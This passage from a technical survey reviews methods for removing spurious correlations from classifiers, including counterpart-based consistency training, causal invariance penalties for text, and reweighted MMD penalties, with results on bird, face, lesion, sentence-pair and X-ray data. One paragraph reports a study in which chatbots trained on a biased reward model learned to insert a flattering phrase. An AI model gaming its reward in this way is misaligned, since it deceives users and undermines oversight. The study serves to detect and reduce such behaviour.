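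With two equally common subgroups, the estimate cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The features from adversarial training reach this maximum, so the zigzag can be identified from them essentially perfectly. The adversary removed none of this information, so the row cannot show how removing it would have affected accuracy.

The setting was also unfavourable to adversarial training. A training digit's class predicts its subgroup with 99% accuracy, so the features can add at most 0.056 nats of information about the subgroup. Hiding the zigzag therefore lowers the encoder's loss very little, unless the loss gives rare subgroups extra weight, as Li and colleagues' does. Goel and colleagues chose −0.10 for the strength of the adversarial term, from two negative and two positive values. One sign rewards hiding the subgroup and the other rewards revealing it, but they do not say which.

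Group DRO is the more informative comparison because its objective does not penalize subgroup information, yet the estimate of that information fell by half. Learning to classify the rare groups may make features less dependent on the subgroup. If so, low subgroup information is partly a result of good worst-group performance rather than its cause. Group DRO also reached 93.3% while its features kept a good deal of subgroup information.

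CAMEL's figure of 0.02 nats is a lower bound. Even if it were exact, it would allow a total variation distance of up to 0.20. The accuracy gaps were much smaller, at 0.96 percentage points for even digits and 0.17 for odd digits.

### Photographs and skin lesions

On Waterbirds, CAMEL raised worst-group accuracy to 89.1%, compared with 83.8% for group DRO and 72.7% for ERM. Its accuracy was between 89.6% and 90.8% in all four groups. But accuracy on the largest group, landbirds on land, fell from 98.9% with ERM to 90.8% with CAMEL.

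For CelebA, Goel and colleagues strengthened the correlation by cutting the number of non-blond women in training from 71,629 to 4,054. CAMEL reached 83.9% and group DRO 82.2%, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of group DRO's three runs (3.1 points). CAMEL's accuracy still differed by 8.1 points between blond women and blond men, so its features cannot have been independent of subgroup within the blond class. Goel and colleagues estimated the subgroup information in the features only for the digits. Invariant features would produce the nearly equal accuracies seen on Waterbirds, but features that differ between subgroups can also produce equal accuracies.

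The skin-lesion data come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. About half of the benign images show a coloured bandage, but none of the malignant ones do. CAMEL can therefore pair only benign images. CAMEL's worst-group accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 65.6% for ERM and 65.0% for group DRO.

Most of this gain came from malignant lesions, where accuracy rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. Much of the gain could come from a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant, because CAMEL's objective gives the rare malignant class as much weight as the benign class. AUROC was 92.5% for both ERM and CAMEL, so both ranked malignant lesions above benign ones equally well. Invariance between subgroups does not explain the rise in malignant accuracy, because the malignant class has only one subgroup in these data.

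Goel and colleagues also pasted bandages onto malignant images. Heat maps of the regions behind a prediction showed that ERM responded to the bandage and CAMEL to the lesion. The heat maps are better evidence about the shortcut, but they are illustrations and don't measure accuracy.

### Which part of CAMEL helps

CAMEL differs from ERM in its objective, its training images and its consistency penalty. Goel and colleagues varied some of these on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the consistency penalty compares different kinds of images, at three values of λ.

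| Images compared | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images of the same class on different backgrounds | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Rotated, flipped, recoloured or partly masked versions | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| CycleGAN versions (CAMEL) | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| CycleGAN versions plus the generic changes | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

The first row supports using coupled sets, since enforcing consistency between arbitrary birds of the same class reached 74.2% at best, compared with 89.1% for counterparts. But the first row also adds no new images. A network that has memorized its 56 waterbirds on land already gives them the same prediction as the other waterbirds, so the consistency penalty has little to correct. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of better pairs with the effect of more varied data.

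The second row suggests that variety in the training images helps. Rotations and colour changes usually don't change the background type, so they do not produce counterparts, yet they came within 0.6 points of CAMEL's best result. But CAMEL at its best setting had a smaller accuracy gap between backgrounds, 3.1 points against 6.5. Goel and colleagues also found that the consistency penalty reduced overfitting to the 184 landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier obtained large gains for group DRO with a plain penalty on weights.

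Generated images alone explain little of the improvement. Training with ERM on the CycleGAN images, without the rest of the method, gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%. Using images from another model, Augmented CycleGAN, gave 63.1%, which is lower than without any generated images. The remaining explanations are the robust objective and the consistency penalty. Separating their effects requires a run with the class-wise objective and no penalty.

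### RealPatch: matching real images

*RealPatch* (2022), by Romiti, Inskip and colleagues, reports that run, using real counterparts instead of generated ones. A pre-trained network first turns each image into a feature vector. Logistic regression then uses the vector to estimate the probability that the image belongs to subgroup 1, called a propensity score in causal inference. RealPatch can drop images with extreme scores, typically below 0.1 or above 0.9, because the other subgroup contains no similar images. It matches each remaining image to the nearest image in the other subgroup. Training applies CAMEL's class-wise objective to all the data and CAMEL's self-consistency loss to the matched pairs.

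On CelebA, matching raised the number of features with nearly equal means in the two subgroups from 348 to 1,977 out of 2,048. The procedure does not use the class, and Romiti and colleagues observe that matched faces often, but not always, share a hair colour. When a pair contains a blond woman and a dark-haired man, the consistency loss, much like marginal matching, makes two predictions more similar when they should differ.

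The next table compares worst-group accuracies from the two papers. Romiti and colleagues got their CAMEL figures by running the original code themselves.

| Training | Waterbirds, Goel | Waterbirds, Romiti | CelebA, Goel | CelebA, Romiti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.7% | 66.9% | 62.2% | 55.3% |
| Group DRO | 83.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% | 63.4% |
| Class-wise objective only | | 83.1% | | 83.0% |
| CAMEL | 89.1% | 76.8% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
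| RealPatch | | 84.4% | | 84.8% |

The class-wise objective alone accounts for most of the improvement over ERM. Matched pairs added 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.9 on CelebA, but the standard deviation across three runs on Waterbirds was at least 2.5 points. On a small set of camera-trap photographs of two animal species, the three methods tested were within 1.3 points of one another.

Romiti and colleagues could not replicate CAMEL's original result on Waterbirds. Their three runs had a standard deviation of 18 points, and the average fell to 68.1% when they used the model from the last epoch instead of the one that did best on validation data. However, they drew a new data split for each run, whereas Goel and colleagues kept one split and changed only the random seed. Romiti and colleagues also found the original procedure for choosing a model unclear. In the generated images, they saw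 that CycleGAN often removed the bird when changing the background from land to water. Such an image is not a counterpart, and training for consistency with it teaches the classifier to predict the class from an empty scene.

Another experiment covers 211 activities, such as pumping or curling, with the sex of the person as the attribute. Under class-conditional invariance, a classifier cannot guess sex more accurately from the model's predictions than from the true activity labels. After ordinary training it could, with 76.8% accuracy from the predictions and 68.4% from the true labels. Training on matched data lowered these accuracies to 68.8% and 55.1%, and mean average precision on the activities fell from 41.1 to 38.7.

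### Diffusion models in place of CycleGAN

Later methods use diffusion models, which produce far better images. *DDB* (2025) turns majority-group images into minority-group ones by altering the object and keeping the background, then uses them to balance the training data. *SAGE* (2026) needs no subgroup labels. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 41.1 points over ERM, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%.

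Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, come closest to real coupled sets. They use a segmentation model to cut out each bird and a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds around it, so the bird stays the same. They first train the encoder to give two versions of the same bird similar features, then train it with group DRO.

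This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the pairing and applied group DRO directly to the same generated images, accuracy was 89.6%. Using the same images in both runs isolates the value of pairing better than Goel and colleagues' ablation did. The difference of 2.9 points is modest, and group DRO on the original images already reached 91.6% in Yadav and colleagues' comparison, with a standard deviation of 1.3. (Goel and colleagues reported a lower figure for group DRO partly because they did not crop away any background, which made the task harder.) Yadav and colleagues also start the final stage with two epochs in which all groups have equal weight. Leaving these out lowered accuracy by about 4.8 points, more than leaving out the pairing did.

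## Text classifiers: which condition the causal structure calls for

CAMEL and its successors penalize a classifier for treating an image and its counterpart differently, so they need a way to produce counterparts. This is harder for text, because few programs can reliably rewrite a review so that only its sentiment changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) instead derives conditions that can be enforced with ordinary data. The condition is either class-conditional or marginal invariance, depending on the causal relationships among the text, the label and the attribute.

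### Predictions that ignore a change in A

Developers often test a text classifier by changing something that should not matter, for example by replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", and checking whether the prediction changes. To formalize such tests, let X(a) be the text that would have existed if the attribute had been a and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to A if

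f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

for all values a and a′, except in cases of probability zero. The definition concerns individual texts. Each review exists in only one version, so ordinary data cannot show directly whether a predictor meets it.

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts by causal ties. A does not influence the first part, W. The second depends on A but has no causal link to the label, and the third has causal links to both. The parts need not be separate words, and nobody has to identify them. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only W.

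### Two causal graphs

In the causal graph, arrows run from the attribute to the text and from the text to the label. The example is a program that uses the text of a product review (X) to predict whether shoppers will vote it helpful (Y), ideally without regard to the review's sentiment (A). Shoppers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label. Sentiment can affect the votes through the text, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more useful review.

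In the anti-causal graph, arrows run from both the label and the attribute to the text. Here the model predicts the star rating (Y) of a film review, and the attribute is the film's genre (A). The reviewer's opinion and the genre both affect the wording. If replacing the name of the comedy actor Adam Sandler with that of the romance actor Hugh Grant changes the predicted rating, the model is using genre.

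In either graph, Y and A can also be associated for reasons unrelated to the text. Under confounding, an unobserved cause, such as product type, influences both. Books may attract more positive reviews than clothes, and book buyers may also give helpful votes more readily. Under selection, whether an example enters the dataset depends on both Y and A. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will be associated with high ratings in the data even if it isn't in general.

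Veitch and colleagues call the association purely spurious if, given A, W contains all the information the text has about Y. This condition would fail if enthusiastic writers wrote longer, more useful reviews.

### The signature theorem

A counterfactually invariant predictor is a function of W, so every independence that holds for W also holds for the predictor. Veitch and colleagues derive these independences from the causal graphs and call them signatures.

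| Graph | Why Y and A are associated | Predictions must be independent of A |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | Within each class |
| Causal | Confounding only | Overall |
| Causal | Selection only, and purely spurious | Within each class |

The theorem has no entry for causal data with both confounding and selection.

In the anti-causal case, the label causes W, which might be the words of praise in a review. Among reviews with the same rating, genre gives no further information about W, so class-conditional invariance holds. Marginal invariance fails if some genres get higher ratings, as it did for the model that recognized every bird.

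Confounding in the causal case has the opposite effect. Suppose that half of all reviews are about books, that book reviews are always positive and other reviews always negative, and that half of each kind are informative. Readers vote a review helpful if it is informative or about a book. A predictor that uses only informativeness is counterfactually invariant, and its predictions are independent of sentiment overall. But among helpful reviews, all the negative ones are informative, since none are about books, compared with half of the positive ones. The predictor's output distributions for the two subgroups in this class therefore have a total variation distance of 0.5, so a class-conditional penalty would penalize the predictor even though it is counterfactually invariant.

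In the causal case with selection, W and A are linked only through Y and the rule for including examples, so holding Y fixed removes the link. This requires the association to be purely spurious. Otherwise, sentiment also affects Y through the text, and fixing Y would link W and A, as in the book example.

The two kinds of independence generally conflict when Y and A are associated, so one has to choose between them. Choosing requires knowing how the data arose, which may not be possible to determine from the data alone. In the fairness literature, counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute is called counterfactual fairness. By the theorem, it implies demographic parity in the confounded causal case and equalized odds in the other two cases.

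### Why the signature is not enough

A predictor can have the right signature and still change its prediction for individual texts when A changes. The signature only constrains distributions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as with the feature that was 1 for gulls on water and pelicans on land. Veitch and colleagues add that independence in the data does not prove that A has no effect on the prediction, because the data may lack some values of A or the graph may omit a common cause of A and X.

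Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how little the signature guarantees. Suppose a classifier predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. If every review were rewritten with the opposite sentiment, the share of predictions that change could be anything from 0 to 100%, and all these possibilities fit the same observed data. They prove that no set of independence conditions puts a general bound on this share. (The prediction rates themselves can help. If the classifier predicts "helpful" for 10% of reviews in both subgroups, at most 20% of its predictions can change.)

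Fawkes and Evans also find that counterfactual invariance may leave a classifier with little information for prediction. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use only variables A does not affect. If sentiment influenced every variable a classifier used, the classifier would have to make the same prediction for every review to be invariant.

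### When the invariant predictor is the best one

Veitch and colleagues consider new datasets in which the causal graph and the class shares P(Y) stay the same but the confounder or the selection rule changes. They prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data then also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors on the new data. For anti-causal data, the reason is short. The best prediction from W is

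P(Y | W) ∝ P(W | Y) P(Y),

and neither factor on the right changes. For causal data the association must be purely spurious, and under confounding the effects of W and the confounder on Y must also add up without interacting. If informative reviews earned votes for books but not for clothes, the relation between W and Y would change with the share of books.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another, and a predictor that uses A may perform better than all of them. Suppose a phrase praising the jokes appears only in positive reviews of comedies. Changing the genre can remove the phrase, so an invariant predictor has to ignore it. But the phrase always indicates a positive review, so a model that uses it does better on every dataset where it occurs. Veitch and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which X = 1 only if Y and A are both 1.

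The invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss if, besides the conditions above, the association between A and Y is purely spurious and every value of A occurs with at least two labels. Under these conditions, any model that does better in one dataset by using the association does worse in another where the association is reversed.

### Experiments with BERT

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, an early pretrained language model. They added either a marginal penalty, the MMD between the two subgroups' predictions, or a conditional penalty, which computes that MMD within each class and sums the results. Both penalties act on the logarithms of the predicted class probabilities, so these experiments test invariance of the predictions rather than of the features. Batches of 1,024 examples and fairly balanced groups made the MMD much easier to estimate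 than it would be on Waterbirds.

The first test used an artificial attribute in a task of predicting whether a clothing review had a high star rating. A coin flip decided which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words such as "the", so swapping the suffix gives an exact counterfactual. Resampling then made the suffix value agree with the label in only 30% of cases, so a model could reach 70% accuracy from the suffix alone. The data are anti-causal because people write the text to explain their rating.

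With the conditional penalty, as few as 1.4% of predictions flipped when the suffix changed, and accuracy on data like the training set hardly fell. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy was then very low.

The second test used real reviews, with high or low star ratings as a proxy for positive or negative sentiment. The label was whether a review had many helpful votes in the causal data, and whether the product was tagged "Clothing" in the anti-causal data. Veitch and colleagues again set the agreement between label and sentiment at 30%, by subsampling the anti-causal data and using different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in the causal data. They then replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

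On both datasets, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. The marginal penalty made them more sensitive on the anti-causal data, so using the wrong penalty can be worse than using none. The swaps are a rough test because they change only listed adjectives, and other words also carry sentiment. In the causal data, the confounding comes from a labelling rule that uses the rating directly, which is simpler than most confounding in practice.

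Veitch and colleagues also tested these models on data where sentiment and label agreed more or less often than the 30% in training. As agreement rose, ordinary BERT's accuracy fell steeply, and on the causal data it was worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy on the shifted sets but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, where the spurious correlation still helped.

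### Negation in sentence pairs

The last experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The label indicates whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Pairs with a negation word such as "not" in the second sentence are contradictions much more often than other pairs, so Veitch and colleagues, like Sagawa and colleagues before them, used the presence of negation as the attribute. The data are anti-causal because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label.

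The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy across the six combinations of label and negation, but slightly lowered average accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label and worst-group accuracy fell to zero, as with the constant representation.

Negation fits this theory poorly, though. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that many so-called spurious features in language are necessary, though not sufficient, for the right answer. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential compounds over time, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. A model that made the same prediction with and without "not" would get one of the two cases wrong.

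Class-conditional invariance does not have this problem, since a perfect classifier's predictions always satisfy it, even though the classifier has to use the negation. The MNLI result is therefore evidence that the class-conditional penalty can raise worst-group accuracy, but not that counterfactual invariance is the right goal. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) offers a way to separate the two concerns, noting that the frequency of negation may vary between datasets, so a competent model should not depend on negation being rare.

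Removing a necessary feature from the representation is riskier. Joshi and colleagues removed word overlap between the two sentences, another cue in MNLI, by repeatedly projecting out the directions from which a linear classifier could recover it. Accuracy on the minority group had dropped sharply by the time the cue was largely gone. Removing an irrelevant cue, a "!!" they had added, did little harm.

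Veitch and colleagues require W to be independent of A apart from any link through Y. They acknowledge that if a common cause connects W and A, the penalties discard useful information. This could happen if some kinds of product attract both angrier and better-informed reviewers. Veitch and colleagues also leave open how to apply the method to tasks with more complicated causal structures, such as question answering.

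### Errors in the labels and selection on the inputs

Anthis and Veitch (2023) extend the correspondence to a third condition in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They consider three ways a dataset can be biased.

Under measurement error, A affects the recorded label but not the true one. For example, race may affect whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits it. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to demographic parity. Under selection on the label, an example's chance of entering the data depends on A and Y, as when both illness and wealth make a laboratory test more likely. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to equalized odds. Under selection on the predictors, that chance depends on A and X, as when a bank has data only on customers with certain financial records. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds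 to calibration, the earlier sufficiency condition applied to predictions.

They ran a test on US census data with a simulated attribute, introducing each bias in turn. They trained a model on X and A and averaged its predictions for A = 0 and A = 1, weighted by the subgroup shares. If the association is purely spurious, the averaged predictor is counterfactually fair. The table shows how far this predictor was from meeting each condition.

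| Bias in the training data | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Under each bias, the gap is near zero only for the condition that matches it. Under measurement error, the fair predictor was also more accurate on data without the bias than the model that used A directly (82.0% against 80.3%). The same was true under selection on the label (86.6% against 85.7%), while under selection on the predictors both reached 87.0%.

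The experiment starts from a fair predictor and measures its signature. Anthis and Veitch also claim the converse, that a predictor with the right signature is counterfactually fair, if faithfulness holds. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption rules out the cases that Fawkes and Evans describe.

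Faithfulness is least plausible when a training penalty has produced the independence. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives an example in reply to a different paper. The example standardizes a score within each subgroup by subtracting the subgroup's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the standardized score has the same distribution in every subgroup, so demographic parity holds. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on how a person's score in one subgroup correlates with the score the same person would have had in the other, and no experiment can measure that. Silva compares enforcing independence in this way to creating an unfaithful distribution.

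### Tests on later language models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply both penalties to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses to guide its further training. Their models are based on Llama-3 8B, and the two classes are the responses that people preferred and those they rejected. In one dataset, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the start of the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained chatbots on the rewards and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

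Wang and colleagues derive only the marginal penalty from their causal graph and add the conditional penalty as a variant. But in this dataset the phrase was placed according to the label, so the label causes the phrase. The conditional penalty's advantage therefore fits the theorem of Veitch and colleagues better than it fits Wang and colleagues' graph.

Their other results are mixed. On film reviews that mention a concept such as music or comedy, sentiment accuracy averaged 73.9% with the ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the marginal penalty and 57.6% with the conditional penalty, although the conditional penalty reduced the bias most. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the conditional penalty was slightly ahead, with at least 97% accuracy for every concept. In both tasks, the conditional penalty conditioned on whether an answer was correct, not on the review's sentiment.

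A different approach uses the same penalty for every causal structure. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used invariant risk minimization to train linear classifiers on frozen features from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They created a shortcut through confounding, selection, or a direct effect of the label, on two causal datasets and one anti-causal dataset. When the shortcut was reversed at test time, accuracy was 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than with ERM across all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset. On data like the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower.

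So the penalty does not always have to match the causal structure, as long as the training data come from environments where the shortcut differs in strength. Veitch and colleagues' method needs only one environment but requires labels for A. Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, and their anti-causal result depends on stable class shares.

They also inserted actors' names into film reviews, adding Morgan Freeman's to positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

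Chatbots often give open-ended answers that have no class label to condition on. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore return to explicit counterparts, using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the pairs where this difference should not affect the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender, partly because the reward model's scores also depended on them.

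Demir and colleagues tried four training objectives that link the two prompts in a pair. All four slowed the growth of this dependence, but none prevented it. The most literal objective penalized differences in next-word probabilities. It did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers, where the model inserted short demographic phrases and its two responses became less alike as they grew longer.

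## Reweighting the data so that the two conditions agree

For anti-causal data, the theory of Veitch and colleagues calls for class-conditional invariance, which conflicts with marginal invariance when class and attribute are correlated. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) remove the correlation by weighting the training examples. They can then use a marginal penalty, which does not require splitting the examples by class.

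### The weights

An example with class y and attribute value a gets the weight

u(y, a) = P(y) P(a) / P(y, a).

The weight u(y, a) is the share of the data that group (y, a) would have if Y and A were independent, divided by the share it actually has. After weighting, the group's share of the total weight is P(y, a) u(y, a) = P(y) P(a), so Y and A are independent in the weighted data. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 1,000 images with 95% correlation and to the real Waterbirds training set.

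| Group | Example: images | Weight | Weighted count | Waterbirds: images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 0.53 | 250 | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 10 | 250 | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 10 | 250 | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 0.53 | 250 | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

The weights make the groups equally large only if the classes and subgroups already are. In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds still make up 77% of the data after weighting, but 74% of each class now has a land background.

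Reweighting cannot correct for an empty group, such as malignant lesions with bandages in the skin-lesion data. Unequal weights also make averages noisier. The 1,000 images are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones, and the 4,795 Waterbirds images to about 1,190, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σu)²/Σu².

### What holds in the weighted data

The weights depend only on Y and A, so they do not change the distribution of features within a group. Class-conditional invariance therefore holds in the weighted data exactly when it holds in the original data. What changes is the pooled distribution in each subgroup. Writing P° for probabilities in the weighted data,

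P°(Φ | A = a) = Σ_y P(y) P(Φ | Y = y, A = a).

Under class-conditional invariance, no term on the right-hand side depends on a, so marginal invariance follows. For a feature that perfectly encodes the bird type, the weights reduce the total variation distance between the feature's distributions on different backgrounds from 0.90 to zero.

The converse can fail. Let Φ = Y XOR A, which is 1 for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water and 0 for the other two groups. In the weighted example, Φ is 1 for half of the images on each background, so marginal invariance holds. But within each class, Φ determines the background. A classifier that predicts "waterbird" when Φ = 1 is right for every image on land and wrong for every image on water.

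The converse does hold if Y is recoverable from Φ, meaning that Y = g(Φ) for some function g. For any set B of feature vectors, whether "Φ is in B and the class is y" then depends only on Φ, so under marginal invariance this event has the same probability in every subgroup. Dividing by P(y), which is also the same in every weighted subgroup, gives P(Φ ∈ B | Y = y, A = a), which therefore does not depend on a. The argument does not apply to the XOR feature because it takes the value 1 in both classes.

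When labels are recoverable, the total variation distance between the weighted subgroups equals the average of the distances within the classes, weighted by P(y). The overall distance can therefore be small even when the distance within a rare class is large. On Waterbirds, if the overall distance is 0.05, the distance among waterbirds can be up to 0.22.

### The weighted penalty and its bound

Makar and colleagues minimize

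Σ u_i × loss_i + α × MMD²(features with A = 0, features with A = 1),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The MMD also uses the weights: each pair of examples counts in proportion to the product of their two weights.

With unlimited data, weighting the loss would be enough. Makar and colleagues assume that the class affects the input X only through some part of it, X*, which can be computed from X. Under this assumption, the best predictor in the weighted data uses only X*, and it has the lowest loss of all predictors whose loss does not depend on P(A | Y).

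The penalty is meant to help when data are limited. For a linear classifier, it restricts the parameters along the direction that separates the average inputs of the two subgroups. Suppose inputs vary by up to B₁ along this direction and by up to B₂ in the others. When Y and A are independent, the bound on the classifier's complexity is proportional to √(B₁² + B₂²) without the penalty, and to B₂ if the penalty reaches zero. If B₁ is twice B₂, the bound shrinks by a factor of √5, as it would with five times as much data. This compares two upper bounds, so the actual gain may differ.

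Makar and colleagues also bound the loss after a shift. If the weighted MMD is at most τ, then

R_target < R_unconfounded + 2τ.

R_unconfounded is the expected loss in the weighted distribution, and R_target is the loss after any change in P(A | Y) that leaves P(Y) and the inputs within each group unchanged. To see why, let D_y = P(y) [R(y, 0) − R(y, 1)] be the loss gap between subgroups in class y, scaled by the size of the class. Then

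R_target − R_unconfounded = β₀D₀ + β₁D₁,

where β_y is the change in the share of class y that has A = 0, and lies between −1 and 1. If the set of functions that defines the MMD contains the loss, |D₀ + D₁| ≤ τ. If the set also contains the loss with its sign reversed in one class, |D₁ − D₀| ≤ τ. Neither |D₀| nor |D₁| can then exceed τ, which gives the bound. (The two inequalities also imply |D₀| + |D₁| ≤ τ, so the bound holds even with τ in place of 2τ.)

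Both functions must depend on Φ alone, so the proof needs Y to be recoverable from the features. Y can't be recovered from the XOR classifier's features. Its MMD is zero and its error rate is 50% in the weighted data, but 100% if every test image has a water background. The functions must also be smooth enough for the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, they can reverse sign between classes only if there is a gap between the classes' features, and a narrow gap makes the bound looser.

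Without the weights, the penalty biases the model, because even the best invariant predictor has a positive MMD when Y and A are correlated. Makar and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that reducing the unweighted MMD below some positive threshold rules out this predictor; there is no such threshold in the weighted data.

### Birds and chest X-rays

For their bird experiments, Makar and colleagues pasted gulls and warblers onto water and land backgrounds and flipped 1% of the labels at random. They trained on data in which bird and background were independent, and on data in which the two matched 90% of the time. Each result is an average over 20 simulations.

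In the independent data, all the weights are about 1, so any improvement comes from the penalty. The penalty still improved AUROC, as the complexity bound suggests. But Makar and colleagues had hand-picked 200 land and 300 water photographs with unmistakable backgrounds. When they used the full set, which includes ponds that mostly reflect trees, no method was clearly better than the others.

On the correlated data, the weighted penalty did best, especially on test sets where the correlation was reversed. Weighting the loss alone did best among the methods without MMD. In the ablation, removing the weights hurt performance the most, but this removed them from both the loss and the penalty.

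The medical experiment used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the attribute. Makar and colleagues removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test set, 50% of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives AUROC averaged over five simulations, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training | Shifted test set | Same distribution as training |
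|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Weighted loss, no penalty | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Marginal penalty, no weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Class-conditional penalty, no weights | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| Weighted loss and weighted penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |

On the shifted test set, adding weights to ordinary training raised AUROC by 0.07, and adding the penalty raised it by another 0.06. The first gain is about one standard error and the second is about three. Part of the second gain may come from model selection, because only the penalized models went through a special validation test.

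The gain from weights is also hard to interpret because ordinary training should do well when sex still predicts pneumonia, yet it reached only 0.71 there, compared with 0.86 for weighted training. These models were trained for 10 epochs. In a later experiment on the same dataset with 50 epochs, Makar and D'Amour found that ordinary training did best on the training distribution.

The best model was not invariant either. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.75 between the two test sets, but would have been the same in both if its scores were independent of sex within each class. The two unweighted penalties gave AUROCs that were more stable but lower.

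### Equalized odds and stable loss

Equalized odds for predicted probabilities keeps the loss constant when P(A | Y) changes, but a constant loss implies equalized odds only in some cases. The loss stays constant under every such change only if the subgroups within each class have the same average loss. With two classes and a loss that counts errors, this condition is equivalent to equalized odds.

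For predicted probabilities, equal average loss across the subgroups of a class is a weaker requirement than independence from subgroup. Suppose a model gives every woman with pneumonia a probability of 0.5, and gives half of the men with pneumonia 0.8 and the other half 0.3125. The average log loss is the same for both sexes, because 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.5². But if doctors follow up only on scores above 0.6, they will find half of the men's cases and none of the women's.

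Makar and D'Amour prove that this discrepancy disappears for the best predictor with a stable loss. Under the assumptions about X* above, that predictor is E[Y | X*], and it satisfies equalized odds for probabilities as well. Requiring equalized odds therefore does not raise the lowest stable loss a predictor can achieve, although it usually lowers accuracy on the training distribution. The result may fail when the attribute changes how the class appears in the input. Their example is a heart condition that looks very different on a child's electrocardiogram than on an adult's.

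They tested this on CheXpert with six test distributions, in which women made up between 10% and 95% of pneumonia patients. Models closer to equalized odds had a more stable loss. The unweighted marginal penalty brought models closer to demographic parity than the weighted one did, but it made their loss less stable and made them depend on sex in the opposite direction.

### Estimating the penalty with few examples

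The class-conditional penalty also targets equalized odds and needs no weights, but it did worse than the weighted penalty in both X-ray experiments. Makar and colleagues attribute this to splitting each batch by class. If 10% of examples are positive, a batch of 16 contains about two positives, and the penalty must compare the two subgroups using only those. In their bird experiments, the weighted penalty was far more accurate at this batch size, and the class-conditional penalty's AUROC varied more at every batch size.

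Weighting adds no information about rare groups, though. About 22% of random batches of 128 Waterbirds images contain no waterbird on land. In such a batch, the weighted penalty compares landbirds on land with a mixture of landbirds and waterbirds on water, so it pushes the features of the two classes together. When a waterbird on land appears, it counts 54 times as much as one on water.

Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the class-conditional MMD on the training and validation data. A large gap means the estimate is unreliable, which is a reason to prefer the weighted penalty. They acknowledge that very uneven weights can make that penalty unstable too.

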